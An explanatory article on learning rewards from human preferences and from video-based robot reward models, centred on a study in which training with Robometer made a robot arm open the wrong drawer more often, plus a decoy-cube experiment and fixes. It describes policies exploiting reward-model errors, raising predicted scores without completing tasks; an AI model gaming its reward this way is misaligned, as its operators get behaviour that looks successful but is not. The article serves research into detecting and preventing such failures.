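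Even with this repair, the policy maximises something slightly different from what the network fitted to people's choices. The network fits those choices with a weighted sum of rewards, in which decisive moments such as a fall count for more. The weights depend on the whole clip, including what happens later, so the policy trains on the unweighted rewards. The policy also sees only the present, while its reward depends on the past. Giving the policy some information about the past lowered the average scores, to 38 in the maze and 77 on the Hopper and Walker recordings, perhaps because the training algorithm's developers had tuned it for policies without such information.

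### Judging the decision instead of the total

Knox and colleagues object to the assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and another might show a car that avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. The first clip has a higher total reward because it contains no damage, but most people would prefer the second.

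They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much its decisions reduced the best return still available. If outcomes aren't random, this is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\right],$$

where $V^*$ is the highest return available from a state. With invented numbers for the two cars:

| Clip | $V^*$ at the start | Reward in the clip | $V^*$ at the end | Regret |
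|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A clip's regret is the negative of its total reward after potential-based shaping with $V^*$ as the potential. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) makes a related proposal, which adds a value for the clip's final state to its total reward.

To test whether regret predicts people's preferences better than summed reward, Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards in a delivery-van game and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret formula did modestly better, giving the choices people made an average probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. These averages are geometric means calculated from the reported losses.

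The regret and summed-reward formulas both led to near-optimal driving with at least about 180 preferences. With roughly 20 to 90, the regret formula succeeded more often. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward formula, which did worse than random driving without them.

Comparisons based on regret can also distinguish between rewards that comparisons based on summed reward can't. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best policies, even if people make no mistakes or episodes vary in length. But the method has to estimate $V^*$ for a reward it hasn't finished learning, which is much easier on a ten-by-ten grid than for a walking robot. It also assumes that people can recognise the best decision.

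The guarantee doesn't extend to different physics, either. Suppose pushing a block sends it left or right with equal probability. A reward of 0 for left and 10 for right gives the push the same average value as a reward of 5 for both, so regret is the same under either reward. On a floor where the block always goes left, the push is worth 0 under the first reward and 5 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem affects any data that depend only on the average value of each action.

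Most methods still assume that people compare clips by summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people actually judge by regret. In the ideal case, the reward model learns a score of 0 for the best action in each situation and a negative score for any other, and maximising the total score still gives the best policy. But comparisons between clips of equal length can't detect a constant added to every score. If that constant makes every score slightly too high, a robot whose episodes can end may do best by never finishing.

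### Changing how people answer

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change people's answers to fit the preference model instead of changing the model. Showing people each clip's total reward or regret made their choices follow that number more closely and improved the learned rewards. But this method requires knowing the true reward, so it is only a proof of concept.

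Training people to calculate either regret or summed reward also changed their choices as the researchers intended. The regret training led to better learned rewards, while the summed-reward training led to comparatively poor ones. When people then moved to a new spaceship game, only the summed-reward training still influenced their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the people trained on regret were tired from learning to judge by it and then learning a new game. Rewording the question was the simplest change, but it had a significant effect only for some combinations of formula and task.

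## A drawer-opening robot trained on a reward model that watches video

Reward models trained on human comparisons usually cover a single task. Newer ones take a video of almost any robot arm and a sentence describing the job, and score how well the robot did it. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used one of these models, Robometer, to train an arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. After training, the arm opened the middle drawer more often, but it also opened the upper drawer by mistake much more often.

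### A video and a sentence in, a score out

A hand-written reward for manipulation depends on quantities such as the height of a brick. A simulator provides these directly, but a real robot has to estimate them from its sensors, and each new task needs a new reward. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoboReward* that reinforcement learning on real robots has been severely limited because people must either label every attempt or tune a reward through long trial and error. A general reward model needs only a camera and an instruction. *LeRobot v0.6.0*, a release of Hugging Face's widely used robot-learning library, includes one such model, Robometer, which can be used as a reward without training it for the task at hand.

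RoboReward takes a video of a whole attempt and scores the final state from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that nothing relevant to the instruction changed, for example because the robot handled the wrong object, and 5 means that the robot met every requirement. Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the progress made so far and the probability that the task is complete at each frame. Given two videos, it also predicts which one shows the better attempt.

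Both reward models are versions of Qwen3-VL, an openly available model that processes images and text, with further training on robot videos. Most recorded robot data show successful demonstrations, so both groups had to create examples of failure. Lee and colleagues kept the video and changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success if the instruction was to do that, a partial success if it was "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure if it was "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short. The resulting training set has 45,072 scored examples. Training without the artificial failures raised the average error of the smaller of their two models from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale.

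Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. In a successful demonstration with $T$ frames, the target for progress at frame $t$ is $t/T$. A failed attempt has no such obvious target, since the robot may make progress and then lose it. They therefore mostly used failures in comparisons, training the model to rank a success above a failure at the same task. They also ran parts of successful videos backwards to imitate lost progress, and paired instructions with videos of other tasks, for which the correct progress is zero. On robots and scenes outside the training data, the rank correlation between Robometer's final scores and the true quality of the attempts was 0.31 without comparisons, 0.54 with them, and 0.64 once the data included real failures.

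These rewards can train real robots. With RoboReward, an arm's success rate at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person supplied the reward. With Robometer, a different arm's success rate at a simple task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes of training. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

### Scores for work the robot hasn't done

Lee and colleagues also tried Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for reasoning about physical tasks, as a reward. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed, and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. Its description of the first video included the gripper closing around the handle and pulling, which the video didn't clearly show.

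Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models with human judgements of real robot videos. The models ranked 72–77% of pairs correctly for picking up and placing objects, but only 52–62% for using tools, where guessing would get 50%. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it down without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models' scores kept rising. Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of recorded failures, which are costly to collect and which researchers often filter out.

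Some errors come from what a camera can't show. According to Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, Robometer receives no contact forces or object positions, so a weak grip may look the same as a firm one. Human viewers once made a similar error when they mistook an empty hand in front of the camera for a grasp.

Policies can learn to exploit such errors. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supply the reward, policies mostly fail by finding behaviour that raises the predicted progress without completing the task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated nut-assembly task in which the predicted reward rose throughout training but the robot never succeeded. Measuring true success would reveal either problem immediately.

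Errors are harder to detect when a robot performs the right action on the wrong object. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave its highest score when a robot picked up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake. The problem also affects newer general-purpose models. In an example from *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a robot dropped a product into the wrong basket, but the scores from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna kept rising.

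### The middle drawer and the upper drawer

Luo and colleagues' arm succeeds if it opens the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the arm fails at the task and opens the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further. The simulator measures both drawers directly, but the reward model never receives these measurements.

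The arm's controller is a diffusion policy, a neural network that starts with random noise and refines it in several steps into a short sequence of movements. It first learned from demonstrations. Each training run then consisted of 40 rounds of 126 attempts, with one reward at the end of each attempt. In five runs, the reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success. Five other runs served as controls and used the simulator's completion signal, which is the distance the middle drawer is open divided by 54 millimetres, capped at 1. The researchers tested every final policy on the same 512 random seeds.

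| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward | 23.1% | 25.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Completion signal | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training with Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training with the completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. Wrong-drawer failures increased more in every Robometer run than in any completion-signal run. With five runs per reward, the chance of such a complete separation in either direction would be 2 in 252 if the choice of reward made no difference. Three more runs with each reward gave the same complete separation.

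For the real arm, Luo and colleagues built a matching cabinet and ran policies from three training runs per reward without further training. Each figure comes from 120 trials, so 24.2% means 29 wrong-drawer failures, compared with 10 for the initial policy. The estimated gap between the two rewards is 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The direction of the effect on hardware is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain.

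The researchers repeated the simulated experiment from a second initial policy, already partly trained with both reward models. They tested each policy on the same seeds before and after training, so they could track how individual attempts changed. Across the five Robometer runs, 302 attempts that had previously failed in ways other than opening the wrong drawer became successes, and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes turned into wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures turned into successes. Training mainly replaced attempts that had achieved little with both correct and incorrect openings, rather than replacing correct openings with incorrect ones.

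Liang and colleagues' own training recipe uses Robometer differently. It subtracts 1 point per step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the attempt when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. On a collection of drawer attempts, this threshold would have ended 89% of the wrong-drawer failures and 73% of the successes, and the wrong-drawer failures would have ended sooner. Opening the wrong drawer was therefore a good way to avoid further penalties. Training with this recipe raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 percentage points and the success rate by 5.7.

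### How an accurate reward model can miss the mistake

Before using a reward model, engineers normally check that it scores successes higher than failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good.

That figure combines two very different comparisons. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer failures and 352 were others, mostly attempts that made little progress. Robometer's AUROC was 0.914 for successes against the other failures but only 0.539 for successes against wrong-drawer failures. The overall value is their weighted average:

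$$\frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

Luo and colleagues then changed only the instruction and scored the same videos again. The table gives Robometer's average estimated probability of success:

| Instruction | Arm opened the middle drawer | Arm opened the upper drawer instead |
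|---|---|---|
| "Open the middle drawer" | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| "Open the top drawer" | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| "Pick up the cup" | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer's score depends on whether the instruction is about opening a drawer, but hardly on which drawer. Its training may explain this. A video of a different task usually shows different movements or objects, so a model can learn to reject it without learning to distinguish two similar drawers in the same cabinet. Luo and colleagues recommend training on videos in which the robot performs the requested action on another object in the scene.

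RoboReward had the same fault, although its scoring rules give 1 out of 5 for handling the wrong object. It also gave the initial policy's attempts an average score of about 4.2, even though five in six failed.

Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83 across three simulated tasks. The drawer results are consistent with this, because success rose. But neither an average error nor a success rate shows which mistakes a policy makes when it fails.

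### Why success and the mistake grow together

A short calculation explains how training can increase both. Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the initial policy produces trajectory $\tau$, $\pi(\tau)$ the probability after training, and $r(\tau)$ the reward model's score. Suppose that training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy:

$$E_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\ln\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}.$$

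A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it started. Now define

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing $\pi_0$ in terms of $\pi^*$ turns the quantity to maximise into

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each trajectory by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the results.

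If $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. An outcome with initial share $p_0$ and average score $\bar r_c$ then ends up with a share of about

$$p_0\left[1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right],$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score over all attempts. The outcome becomes more common if it scores above that overall average. It doesn't have to score above success. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall.

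With invented numbers, suppose that successes score 0.7, wrong-drawer failures 0.65 and other failures 0.1:

| Outcome | Before training | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 37.6% | 68.4% | 94.2% |
| Wrong drawer | 15% | 25.5% | 31.1% | 5.8% |
| Other failure | 65% | 36.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

At $\beta = 0.5$, success rises to about 38% and wrong-drawer failures to about 26%, because both replace low-scoring failures. An engineer who watches only the success rate would see it nearly double. Wrong-drawer failures start to decline only after the other failures have almost disappeared, when the small difference between 0.7 and 0.65 begins to matter.

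If the reward model scores wrong-drawer failures highest, stronger training makes them replace successes. Luo and colleagues saw this in a more restricted experiment, in which training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences for the diffusion policy. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. In another, successes fell from 10 to 4, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 14 to 53. The falling success rate would have revealed the problem in these runs.

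The formula applies only approximately to the main experiment, because training the whole network can also produce movements that the initial policy never made. To test it, the researchers reweighted the initial attempts to match the increase in score that training achieved. For the five-run and three-run Robometer experiments combined, this predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. The actual rises were 10.0 and 10.2. For some other rewards, the predicted changes were much too large, so the formula predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

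### A prediction about two cubes

For a second task, Luo and colleagues worked out the directions before training. The arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy had learned from demonstrations that stacked the decoy half the time, and it chose a cube mainly by position. When it stacked the decoy, it usually left the red cube unstacked, so the relevant comparison was between stacking the decoy and stacking the red cube.

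Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube was there. The researchers therefore predicted that training would increase decoy stacks if a similar-looking decoy occupied that position:

| Cube in the first position | Cube in the second position | Prediction | Decoy stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright red target | Nearly red decoy | Increase | 20% → 69% |
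| Nearly red decoy | Bright red target | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Bright red target | Nearly red or blue decoy | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the last arrangement, where training used both decoys, Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue decoy, and its scores averaged over both decoys favoured the red cube's position. When the reward came from the simulator's own success test, decoy stacks disappeared in every arrangement.

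Swapping the two cubes alone changed Robometer from a harmful reward to a useful one, which is strong evidence for the explanation. The result also shows that someone has to work out which outcomes compete. In the second arrangement, decoy stacks scored 0.52 on average, above the overall average of 0.34, so by the rule used for the drawers, they should have increased. The correct comparison was with stacks of the red cube, which scored 0.73.

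Luo and colleagues turn this into a check to run before training. An engineer runs the initial policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores all the attempts with the reward model. If the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the outcomes they compete with, training will probably make them more common. The check predicted the result correctly in all nine main experiments, and seven of those predictions were made before training. It takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a real robot, a person can label the videos.

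### Putting the other objects back

Stopping training early doesn't solve the problem, because wrong-drawer failures rose along with success from the first test during training. Scoring each video under both instructions and subtracting the "open the top drawer" score from the "open the middle drawer" score made the problem worse. Naming the top drawer had raised the scores of correct openings, so the subtraction ranked most wrong-drawer failures above successes.

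In Luo and colleagues' fix, after each attempt the simulator returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named object where they are, and renders the eight frames again for Robometer to score. If the arm opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer back where it started, so the attempt no longer looks like a success. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61.

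With this reward, success at the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9, almost the same as with the completion signal. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. In the cube arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82%, and the arm never stacked the decoy. Re-rendering the frames without resetting the objects didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset.

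Re-rendering needs no labelled attempts, but it needs a simulator that can restore its saved states and a list of the objects named in the instruction. There is no easy equivalent when training on a physical robot. In simulation, a designer with this information could often write a reward by hand, as with the completion signal. Re-rendering should be most useful when the objects are easy to list but success is hard to define, as in folding a cloth.

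It also hides side effects. If a robot knocks over a glass while opening the right drawer, the new frames show the glass standing. A simple alternative, giving no reward when any other object moves, was too strict for this cabinet. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, the robot also moved another drawer by more than a millimetre, and training with that rule cut successes to 25.

A separate success classifier, built for this task and trained on 384 attempts labelled by the simulator, also worked. Starting from the second initial policy, it raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying its output by the score from Robometer, a general reward model, gave no measurable further improvement in that experiment.

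### A robot that starts out failing

Luo and colleagues studied two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and tested only the drawer task on a real arm. Both tasks place an easy alternative beside the target, and the upper drawer was already partly open. The results show that the problem can occur with two leading reward models, but not how common it is in ordinary use. In Liang and colleagues' own experiment on a real robot, training with Robometer taught the arm to avoid moving the wrong object.

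The low starting success rate also matters. More than two-thirds of attempts failed in some other way, so the average score was low and wrong-drawer failures scored well above it. Suppose instead that the invented robot starts with 90% successes, 5% wrong-drawer failures and 5% other failures, with the scores still 0.7, 0.65 and 0.1. The average score is now about 0.67, so wrong-drawer failures score slightly below it and training makes them rarer. The same reward model could therefore be harmful early in a robot's training and harmless later.

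The check also works only if someone already suspects that the arm might open the wrong drawer and counts how often it does. If the initial policy never touches the upper drawer, there are no attempts on it to score, and the check can't give a warning even if the arm starts opening that drawer during training.
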